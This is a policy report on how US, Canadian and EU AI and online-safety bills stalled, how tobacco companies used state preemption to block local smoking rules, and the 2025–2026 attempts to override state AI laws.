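Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act in May 2025. In March 2026 the House committee approved a rewritten version without any Democratic votes. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this was at least the third rewrite in two years meant to win over House Republicans and protect the bill in court. The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to reach the floor without Democratic support, because its backers could lose only one Republican vote and more than one Republican was critical of it.

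In June, Guthrie and the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a new text. Politico reports that the text set national minimum standards, let states go further and left out language overriding state AI laws. The House passed it 267–117 on 29 June 2026, but without the duty of care. Guthrie called it a "workable compromise". The Record reports that Blackburn and Blumenthal called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability".

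The Senate committee took up the original bill after pressure from bereaved parents, who chanted "Mark it up" at Ted Cruz, the committee's chair and a supporter of the bill, at a rally in May. The committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on 5 August, according to CT Mirror (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* reports 75 co-sponsors, well over the 60 votes needed for cloture.

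A chamber can block a stronger bill without voting against child safety by passing a weaker one of its own. The record does not show that House leaders intended this. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who voted for the House version, called it a good first step, and the free-speech objection is serious. But the effect in 2026 was that each chamber supported a bill the other would not accept. Unless both pass the same text before 3 January 2027, the Kids Online Safety Act will lapse for the third time since 2022.

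### Lost bills in Canada and the European Union

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have put duties on the makers and operators of "high-impact" AI systems, a category the government would define later. Critics objected to the missing definition and the lack of consultation. A House of Commons committee was still working through the bill at the end of 2024.

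On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament would be prorogued until 24 March. *Prorogation* ends a session, and government bills that have not become law die with it unless the Commons votes to revive them. An election followed in April, and the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the government would not bring the Act back wholesale. Trudeau prorogued Parliament to give his party time to choose a new leader, and there is no sign that he meant to kill the AI bill. The bill was more exposed to such an event because it had already spent two and a half years in Parliament.

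The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, opposed the decision, but the Commission completed the withdrawal that October.

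The announcement came on the same day that US Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, denied that American pressure was the reason, and the timing alone doesn't prove her wrong. The Commission also had a substantive argument for withdrawing the proposal, because a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. But that law deals with injury, property damage and lost data, whereas the proposal could also have helped victims of discrimination by AI systems.

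### The AI bills of 2026

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act with Blumenthal on 29 September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, lists one of that committee's 28 members as a co-sponsor and shows no action after the referral.

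In September 2026, AI company employees' warnings about their own products and several hacking incidents involving AI agents revived interest in the bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote. But according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), the majority leader, John Thune, was working with Klobuchar on a different bill that he considered the "right approach". Cruz, whose committee held the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, was working on Thune's bill too. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, said he did not see any AI proposal getting a vote and pointed to the tight schedule.

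The leaders' preferred bill did not move either. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it within a week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the *lame duck*, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess.

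Two senators tried to advance bills by unanimous consent instead. On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul offered a study committee, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought consent for a bill on AI risk management and security, but Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

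Both objections were public, and Paul's was a reasonable complaint about a broad mandate moving very quickly. The objections stopped the bills only because leaders were unwilling to give the bills floor time.

Hawley and Blumenthal's other AI bill shows how much the choice of committee matters. The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, went to the Judiciary Committee, on which both men sit, and passed 22–0 on 30 April 2026. Hawley then demanded an immediate floor vote from Thune and threatened to force one, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. On 30 September Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support the testing bill, while Hawley was promoting a separate bill on liability for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The testing bill has not had a committee vote, and without one it has almost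 no chance of passing both chambers before it lapses in January.

### What the new majority can change

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and will take over the power to keep AI bills off the floor from Johnson, Thune and Cruz. Cantwell, who wants independent testing of AI models, is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, so a new version of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have a much better chance of a hearing. Van Hollen's plan for the Senate also includes mandatory independent evaluations.

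The 60-vote threshold and the hold remain. Giella cites a tally of senators' positions in the Democratic leadership race that adds up to about 56. If the new majority is that size, it will need at least four Republicans to end debate on any AI bill. Hawley would probably be one, but most Republicans at his September hearing stressed competition with China. President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", can also veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. A minority of senators or the President therefore becomes the most likely obstacle, in place of a chair who schedules nothing, and would have to oppose the bill more openly.

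### Ways to force a vote

House members can bypass their leaders with a *discharge petition*, which forces a bill out of committee and onto the floor if 218 members sign. The committee must first have had the bill for 30 legislative days, which can take months because only days when the House meets count. The signatures are public, so members of the majority party who sign are openly defying their leaders.

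In November 2025 a petition forced a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Johnson had resisted a vote for months, but once members had to vote, the bill passed 427–1. A petition can force a vote in only one chamber, though. Another petition led the House to pass an extension of health insurance subsidies in January 2026, but the Senate did not pass it.

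Senate rules let senators put a new bill directly on the calendar without sending it through a committee. Hawley and Blumenthal could have done this with their testing bill, but Thune would still have controlled when it came up.

Sponsors can also attach a bill to legislation that Congress has to pass. In spring 2024 Blackburn and Blumenthal tried and failed to add the Kids Online Safety Act to a bill renewing the Federal Aviation Administration's authority. A bill forcing the sale of TikTok had stalled in the Senate, but that April congressional leaders put it into a foreign aid package that became law within days. The method seems to work best when leaders want the bill. Opponents of safety laws have also used it to try to override state AI laws.

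Passing a bill early in a Congress gives the other chamber time to act. The Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, passed the Senate in December 2024 but lapsed when that Congress ended a month later. Its sponsors immediately reintroduced it, and the Senate passed it in February 2025. The House followed in April by 409–2, and it became law in May.

The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, had a similar start. The Senate passed it in July 2024, and it lapsed in the House. The Senate passed it again on 13 January 2026, with almost a year left in that Congress, but in June a tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) still showed no House action.

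## How weaker laws override stronger ones: tobacco, spam and chemicals

Opponents of a safety rule sometimes do best by getting a weaker law passed to block stricter ones. This tactic relies on *preemption*, in which a higher level of government's law displaces the laws of a lower level. For example, a state can enact a mild smoking law that forbids cities to go further. Cities with stricter rules then lose them, while every legislator who voted for the law can claim to have acted against smoking. The best-documented users of preemption are the US cigarette companies, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release the documents in which they planned it.

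### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

*Floor preemption* sets a minimum and leaves stricter lower-level laws in force. *Ceiling preemption* bars lower-level governments from going further than the higher law. A *savings clause* lists the existing laws that a new law leaves untouched. The examples below simplify drafters' wording.

| Type | Specimen | Effect on a stricter city rule |
|---|---|---|
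| Floor | "Every city must meet this standard and may adopt a stricter one." | Stays in force |
| Ceiling | "No city may adopt a rule stricter than, or different from, this Act." | Void |
| Ceiling with no standard | "Only the state may regulate the sale of tobacco." | Void, with nothing in its place |
| Savings clause | "Nothing in this Act affects state laws on fraud." | Stays in force if it is a fraud law |

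ChangeLab Solutions' *Tobacco Point of Sale Preemption Playbook* (2022), a guide for health advocates, calls the result of the third wording a regulatory vacuum. The guide also shows that small details matter. Indiana voids local rules on tobacco sales whatever their date, while Arkansas spared stricter local rules already in place on 1 September 2019.

A state can get much the same effect without banning local laws. Colorado used to withhold a share of its cigarette tax revenue from any community that taxed or licensed cigarette sales itself, and few could afford to lose the money. Courts can also find *implied* preemption in a law that never mentions preemption, if they conclude that the legislature meant to regulate the whole field.

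### Why cigarette companies turned to state legislatures

In 1978 a pollster told the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade association, that the movement for non-smokers' rights was the most dangerous threat the industry had faced. Cities and counties were starting to restrict smoking in restaurants and workplaces, and by the end of 1995 about 1,006 communities had some kind of tobacco ordinance. The companies were good at stopping bills in state capitols, but a city council has only one chamber and few committees where a proposal can stall. "We could never win at the local level," Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said in 1995. His remark appears in *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption*, a collection of industry quotations by the campaign group Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights.

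In 1985 the tobacco industry backed a Florida law that barred future local smoking rules and voided the few that existed. The National Cancer Institute's *The Role of Public Policy Change in Tobacco Control* (2000) treats this as the first state preemption law on tobacco, although New Jersey had overridden local rules on smoking in health-care facilities three years earlier. The number of states with preemption laws listed in official reports rose from three in 1989 to seven in 1991 and 30 in 1998.

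### How the companies got preemption passed

Mississippi had no statewide smoking law, and bills to ban smoking in public places kept dying in committee. Landman's *Corporate Manipulation of America* reproduces parts of an undated Tobacco Institute plan to introduce a state law that would protect smokers and block local ordinances. The Institute would choose the sponsors, set a timeline before anyone introduced the bill, and arrange a "controlled hearing scenario". The industry could already kill smoking bills in committee, but it proposed this one because it wanted the clause preempting local ordinances.

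A 1991 Smokeless Tobacco Council memo described a strategy that tobacco executives had worked out with two senior California legislators. Friendly members would introduce a "Comprehensive Tobacco Control Act" that resembled what health groups were asking for, and the companies would pretend to oppose it. The memo, quoted by the National Cancer Institute, is strong evidence that the companies meant to pass the bill off as a health measure.

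Lobbyists also got preemption clauses into bills that health groups had written. The groups then had to accept the clause or fight their own bill, and their coalitions often split over the choice. The Synar Amendment, a 1992 federal provision, made this tactic easier by threatening to cut a state's addiction treatment grants unless the state banned tobacco sales to minors and enforced the ban. Every state therefore needed a youth tobacco law to protect its grants, which gave legislators a reason to pass one even if they disliked its preemption clause.

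The timing supports this account. CDC's *Preemptive State Tobacco Control Laws* (1999) reports that 76 per cent of state laws preempting local rules on minors' access to tobacco took effect between July 1993 and July 1996.

The tobacco industry used front groups to oppose smoking restrictions. A 1982 study for the Tobacco Institute had found that open industry opposition made people more likely to support such restrictions. Philip Morris gave more than $7 million to launch the National Smokers Alliance in 1993. The group presented itself as a grassroots organisation, but in 1996 members' dues made up just under $74,000 of its more than $9 million in receipts. In New York, the Tobacco Institute secretly funded a restaurant and tavern association that opposed local smoking rules and promoted a state preemption bill. It admitted this only after documents came out in a Minnesota lawsuit.

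### California's public vote

The same proposal went to voters in California. Merlo (1994), a memo by the Philip Morris executive Ellen Merlo, summarises a plan to win statewide preemption by suing San Francisco, creating a "flurry of legislative activity" and putting an initiative on the ballot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tobacco Industry Backs California Smoking Bill* reports that the initiative, Proposition 188, would have replaced about 300 local ordinances with one code that allowed smoking in up to a quarter of a restaurant. Its backers called themselves Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), the proposition would also have overridden a much stricter state law that the governor had just signed.

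The industry spent at least $18.9 million on the campaign and lost by 71 per cent to 29. The defeat fits the companies' own view that they did better when few people were watching. However, one defeat does not prove that voters always reject preemption, and the words "local preemption" in the ballot title probably hurt the industry's chances.

### What the research established

The standard study, *Preemption in tobacco control* (Siegel and colleagues, 1997), combined a database of local ordinances with state tobacco laws, preemption bills from the 1996 state sessions, opinion surveys, newspaper articles and research published since 1984. Several people analysed each bill and law independently, which reduces the risk of individual bias. The study concluded that the tobacco industry had advanced preemption laws in 29 states. It also described three newer methods: amending genuine health bills,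 using the Synar Amendment as a vehicle, and promoting "superpreemption" bills that removed all local control of tobacco.

In 1996 legislators introduced 26 bills containing preemption and enacted two. This time the industry had to get its bills past every veto point, but it could try again each year, while health groups had to defeat every bill. If a state faced one such bill every session, and each had the same 2-in-26 chance of passing independently of the others, the chance that at least one would pass within nine sessions would be about 51 per cent (1 − (24/26)⁹).

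The evidence of intent comes from the companies' own papers, because a bill's text doesn't show why anyone wrote it. In 1994 Tina Walls of Philip Morris wrote that the company was "dead serious about achieving pre-emption in all 50 states". In a 1995 internal speech quoted in SourceWatch's *Preemptive legislation*, another executive, Steven Parrish, counted 17 states won so far. Campaigners chose most of the published quotations, but they give document numbers, so anyone can read the originals. The papers prove what the companies wanted, but not that each legislator who voted for a preemptive law knew the companies' aims. Some restaurant owners also had their own reasons to want one statewide rule.

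### Preemption claims in court

Companies and their allies also sued cities, arguing that state law already preempted their ordinances. In *Tobacco industry litigation to deter local public health ordinances*, Nixon, Mahmoud and Glantz examined 28 communities that faced such suits or threats between 1987 and 2003. Courts upheld 14 of the ordinances and overturned nine, four cities amended or repealed theirs to avoid a lawsuit, and one case was still pending. The industry lost or dropped 16 of the 27 claims of implied preemption. It did best where the legislature had expressly reserved tobacco regulation to the state, which helps explain why it worked so hard to get such provisions into statutes. The researchers chose typical cases and may have missed others, so these are not exact success rates.

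A weak legal claim could still work if a city could not afford to fight it. In 1994 the small city of Puyallup, Washington, passed the state's first smoke-free restaurant ordinance, and the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds funded a lawsuit by nine restaurant owners. The city attorney found nothing in state law against the ordinance, but the council repealed it that December because it feared years of legal bills. Nixon and colleagues think the council overestimated the cost, since Marquette, Michigan, spent only $80,000 taking a similar case to the state supreme court. Marquette lost because a 1978 state law gave restaurants a right to set aside seats for smokers.

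East Brunswick, New Jersey, won a case over cigarette vending machines. Its part-time town attorney offered his firm's help at a discount, and health groups filed briefs in support. The outcome seems to have depended on the town having affordable lawyers as well as on the law.

Savings clauses have also helped cities. A 2009 federal law gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco products, but its savings clause preserved state and local power over sales. When manufacturers challenged New York City's limits on flavoured tobacco, the court cited that clause in refusing to suspend the limits, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *U.S. Smokeless Tobacco Mfg. Co. v. City of New York*. The O'Neill Institute (2022), a health law centre at Georgetown University, reports that every court that had considered such a challenge by then had upheld the state or local limits.

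### Repeal took about eleven years

Crosbie and Schmidt (2020), in a later article also called *Preemption in Tobacco Control*, found that 25 states had preempted local smoke-free rules and that ten of them had fully repealed their preemption laws. Repeal took 11 years on average, but this understates how long preemption laws usually last because it covers only the laws that states repealed.

Preemption seems to have suppressed local lawmaking while it lasted. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) tracked local laws from 1999 to 2021. In Illinois, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws during preemption and 27 did after repeal. In Louisiana, none did before repeal and 21 did afterwards. Nevada and Rhode Island had none in either period. Preemption was associated with fewer localities acting on workplaces (p = 0.002), although its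 association with the *share* of localities acting was weaker (p = 0.064). Opinion may also have turned against smoking in the states that repealed preemption, so some of the later laws might reflect that change.

Delaware was the first state to repeal a ban on local smoking rules, in 2002. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* lists eight more states that followed, some while adopting a statewide smoke-free law and others separately. Combining the two has an advantage, because a legislature that has decided to ban smoking indoors has less reason to stop cities from doing so. In other states, the change came through ballot measures or court rulings. Courts in Kentucky and South Carolina decided that state laws widely thought to block local smoking rules did not.

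Colorado took longer to lift its restrictions on local governments. In 2010 the state's tobacco control programme brought together officials, researchers, campaigners and young people, who recommended the change. The legislature made it in 2019, by which time Colorado had the country's highest rate of youth e-cigarette use. Voters then approved at least nine local tobacco taxes, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Better Tobacco Control Policy Starts Locally* (2022).

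The repeal campaign did not spread to other tobacco rules. CDC's *State Preemption of Local Tobacco Control Policies* reports that the number of states preempting local smoking restrictions fell from 18 to 12 between 2000 and 2010. The number preempting local advertising limits stayed at 18, and the number preempting youth access rules rose from 21 to 22. The CDC attributes this to campaigners having moved on to smoke-free laws, so few communities were pressing to regain the other powers.

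Health groups also missed a chance to remove preemption when states raised the tobacco sales age to 21. Dobbs, Chadwich and colleagues (2023) found in *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* that seven states added or widened preemption when they raised the age, and none removed it.

Preventing preemption has been easier than repealing it. In 1996 five health organisations formed a "Preemption Strike-force" to help state groups keep preemption out of bills, and fewer preemption laws passed afterwards. Advocates also began to ask for clauses that explicitly preserve local power. Leaving preemption out of a law may not be enough to protect that power. Dobbs and colleagues judged that courts might read preemption into eight of the 18 state age laws that do not mention it.

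### The same device in federal law

After the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and disease, several states considered requiring cigarette health warnings, and the Federal Trade Commission planned to require them on packs and in advertisements. In 1965, Congress required a mild warning on packs but barred any other health statement there and, for several years, any required warning in advertisements. A lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court that manufacturers had feared differing warnings would stop them from doing business nationally.

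Congress widened the clause in 1969 to bar states from imposing rules "based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes. As a result, whether a city's ordinance survived could depend on the reasons the city gave for it. A court struck down New York City's requirement for anti-smoking advertisements on taxis, partly because the ordinance mentioned the health costs of smoking. But an appeals court upheld Baltimore's limits on cigarette billboards, which the city had presented as a way to reduce illegal sales to children. Congress partly lifted the restriction in 2009.

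In September 2003, California banned sending advertisements by email to people who had not agreed to receive them, and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2004. Before then, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on the same day. The federal law lets businesses email anyone until the person asks them to stop. Officials and internet providers can sue under it, but ordinary recipients cannot.

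CAN-SPAM displaced state laws aimed specifically at commercial email, except for rules against falsity and deception. California therefore lost its consent requirement but kept a narrower right to sue over deceptive messages. The Senate had passed its version 97–0 and the House voted 392–5 for a law against spam that legalised much of what California was about to ban. Marketers had lobbied for a national rule, but no equivalent of the tobacco papers shows that displacing California's law was the main aim. The displacement was open, since the clause was in the text and California officials objected to it.

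**Chemicals, 2016.** Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restricted very few chemicals, and states passed their own limits. The Frank R. Lautenberg Act of 2016 strengthened the agency's powers, and the chemical industry wanted preemption in return. The final terms tie the ceiling to federal action:

- Once the EPA restricts a chemical, or finds that it poses no unreasonable risk, states generally cannot restrict it for the same uses and risks.
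- While the EPA is evaluating a high-priority chemical, states cannot adopt new restrictions on it. This pause can last about three years.
- State restrictions adopted before 22 April 2016 remain in force, as do actions under state laws that existed on 31 August 2003. The second date protects Proposition 65, California's law on warnings about toxic chemicals.
- States may still require companies to report or disclose information, and can apply to the EPA for a waiver.

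The pause is the worst part of this bargain for the states, because it stops them from acting before the EPA has decided anything. An industry that expects a strict state rule could benefit from a federal evaluation even if the EPA's findings go against it.

In March 2015 reporters found that the file properties of a draft of the Senate bill listed the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, as the company of origin. The council replied that this did not show who wrote the draft. File properties can carry over from an earlier document, so they are weaker evidence than the tobacco memos. Senators from both parties negotiated the bill over several years, and some environmental groups supported the result.

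### When one rule is better than many

Uniform rules can save a great deal of money. A cigarette maker would struggle to print a different pack for each state, and a business sending email usually cannot tell which state an address belongs to, a reason Congress gave in CAN-SPAM. Uniformity also helps with harms that cross borders, since a state cannot control pollution from upwind factories in other states. These arguments are much weaker for smoking in restaurants, because the smoke stays in the building and the owner knows which local rules apply.

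A federal minimum can also protect people whose state or city would never act. Since December 2019, federal law has banned tobacco sales to anyone under 21, and states remain free to go further. Chakraborty and colleagues cite earlier research showing that state age-21 laws had left poorer counties, and counties with more Black residents, less well covered. The federal minimum covers those counties too, without preventing cities from setting stricter rules. Chakraborty and colleagues also note that preemption is neither good nor bad in itself.

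A ceiling is harder to justify, and the case for one depends mainly on what people get in exchange for the stricter laws they lose. Washington State's courts read its law as barring local smoking rules, but in 2005 voters approved a statewide ban covering workplaces, restaurants and bars, so cities had little left to add. By contrast, JPHMP Direct's *The Consequences of Preemption on Population Health*, a commentary on smoke-free laws, counts eight states that blocked local action while doing nothing themselves. Florida came close to that in 2021, when it raised its tobacco age to 21 and barred local rules on tobacco sales. Federal law had already set the age at 21, so the new law added little besides the bar on local rules.

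CAN-SPAM falls between these cases because it imposes real duties but sets a lower standard on consent than the one it replaced. The federal privacy bill of 2022 raised the same problem, as do the attempts to override state AI laws.

A ceiling leaves no gap if it takes effect only when the higher standard does, as in most of the 2016 chemicals law. Legislators can also make the ceiling temporary. Montana blocked stricter local smoking rules in 2005, but that restriction expired in 2009, the year the state's own smoking ban reached bars and casinos. Because it expired, campaigners did not have to spend a decade getting it repealed.

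## The attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Between May 2025 and December 2026, President Trump, Republican leaders in Congress and a bipartisan group of House members tried to stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Congress has passed none of these proposals. The first would have blocked state laws without offering any federal protection in their place. Later ones are harder to judge because they would have put real duties on the largest AI developers.

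### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a short clause into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill of more than 1,000 pages. The clause would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and laws that treated AI like any other technology. It set no federal safety standard.

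The House passed the bill 215–214 on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said in June that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have defeated the bill that day, although leaders could have dropped the clause and tried again.

Supporters chose a budget bill because Congress can pass one through *reconciliation*, a procedure that limits Senate debate, so opponents cannot filibuster and a simple majority is enough. But the *Byrd Rule* restricts what the bill may contain. Any senator can object to a provision that does not affect federal spending or revenue, or affects them only incidentally, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed this test because it would have barely affected the federal budget.

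Ted Cruz, the Senate Commerce chair, therefore tied the ban to broadband funding. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, his version called the moratorium a "temporary pause". States had to observe it to remain eligible for additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays to extend internet service to places that lack it. A state could still enforce its AI laws if it gave up that money. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, concluded that this complied with the Byrd Rule. Critics argued that the wording could also put the program's original $42 billion at risk.

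### What the 99–1 vote measured

State legislators from all fifty states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed Cruz's proposal. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of its Republican critics, worried about its effect on state laws on children's online safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some of those laws, but she abandoned the deal about a day later.

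Reconciliation limits debate but lets senators offer as many amendments as they like at the end, in a long run of votes known as a vote-a-rama. Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99–1 on 1 July 2025, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no.

Fewer senators opposed preemption than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike the clause, because the deal had collapsed and nobody gained by defending it. The vote also depended on a procedure that let four senators use an amendment to separate the clause from the rest of the bill, which the Senate then passed 51–50. Without the amendment, a Republican who disliked the moratorium could have stopped it only by voting against the party's main tax bill.

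Brett Guthrie, the chair of the House committee that wrote the clause, promised to keep trying and said "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end".

### The defence bill of late 2025

Supporters next turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. News of the plan first appeared on 17 November 2025, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for the liberal Center for American Progress. Trump backed preemption on social media the next day.

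The defence bill gave opponents less opportunity to force a vote. Senior members of the two chambers usually negotiate the final text in private, and it reaches the floor too late for amendments. A senator who objected to one clause could not have forced a separate vote on it, as happened in July, so opponents had to get the clause removed before the negotiators published their text.

On 26 November, House members wrote to the leaders of both parties to oppose any "sweeping moratorium" in the defence bill (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). A bipartisan group of attorneys general also objected. The negotiators left preemption out of the text they released in early December, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would look for another place to put it. This attempt to block state safety laws failed in private and without a recorded vote, as many safety bills do.

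### What an executive order can and cannot preempt

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Federal statutes can preempt state laws, and so can regulations that an agency issues under powers Congress gave it. A president's order instructs federal officials. It cannot cancel a state law by itself, so this one told officials to use indirect methods:

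| Instruction | How it could affect a state law | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Attorney General creates an AI Litigation Task Force | A court strikes the law down | The government needs an existing legal ground |
| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws and withholds some broadband money from those states | The state repeals or stops enforcing the law | Congress controls the conditions on federal spending |
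| Other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants | As above | As above |
| The communications and trade regulators consider federal standards or policies | A valid regulation displaces the law | The agency needs authority from Congress |
| Two White House advisers draft a bill | A statute preempts the law | Congress has to pass it |

The broadband money was what a state had left after paying for its networks. This part of the order revived the main mechanism of Cruz's moratorium, which Congress had just rejected.

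The order suggested that the task force could argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state even though most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Since the order, the task force has gone to court over Colorado's AI law.

An order like this can also discourage state AI laws without a court victory, because a legislature considering a bill has to weigh the cost of a federal lawsuit and the possible loss of grants. Fear of legal bills similarly led the council in Puyallup to repeal its smoking ordinance.

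By its terms, the order exempted state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the state's own purchase and use of AI, but only from the bill that the advisers were to draft. The exemptions do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

### The case for one national rule

In November 2025 Trump called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, 2026). In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung, of the pro-market think tank TechFreedom, argues that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved.

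The argument for uniform national rules is stronger for AI development than it was for smoking in restaurants. A company trains a model once and releases it nationwide, so the strictest large state can effectively set the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. A catastrophe caused by a model would not be confined to one state. Federal agencies also have classified intelligence and technical staff that states lack. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, also wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

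The cost of the patchwork is less clear. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced, or "frontier", models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that complies with the strictest has probably done most of the work needed to comply with the others. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the more ambitious state proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. Future state laws could diverge more, and laws on the use of AI in hiring, housing or health care already vary more widely.

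The White House wanted light regulation as well as uniform rules. A strict national standard would also end the patchwork of state laws, but the executive order aimed for a "minimally burdensome" one. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026

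On 4 June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use or deploy AI.

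In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. They would also have had to hire licensed *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that assess whether those plans are adequate.

The definition of "development" made the ban broad. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the definition covered everything a developer does or directs before deploying a model. Safety testing, protection against theft and the decision whether to release a model all happen in that period, so a state could not have required tests before release, even from a company too small to be subject to the federal duties.

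The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) listed what would happen to particular laws:

- The draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. State attorneys general could enforce the federal version.
- It would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Federal transparency rules would cover only frontier developers.
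- It would preempt part of California's SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. A federal agency would write voluntary standards instead.
- It would preserve product liability claims and general laws on subjects such as civil rights, privacy and copyright.

Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between "federalizing" a state law and preempting it. There was at least a federal duty on the same subject as the frontier laws, but on watermarking the draft would have replaced a legal requirement with a voluntary measure. Trahan's office defended dropping AB 2013 by saying that it applies to developers of every size, including start-ups and volunteers who build open-source models.

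Only the preemption expired after three years. Trahan's office argued that the deadline would force lawmakers to stay engaged, and states would have regained their powers even if Congress did nothing.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft took a floor set by the states and made it a federal ceiling. His group had already started advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The legal research group LawAI judged the draft the best federal attempt to govern frontier AI so far, but advised Congress not to pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

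Two days before the draft came out, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the plan proposed "reverse federalism", which means writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. A leading developer was thus publicly asking for something similar to the draft, but the resemblance does not show that OpenAI shaped the draft, which had been in preparation for some time.

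### The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause

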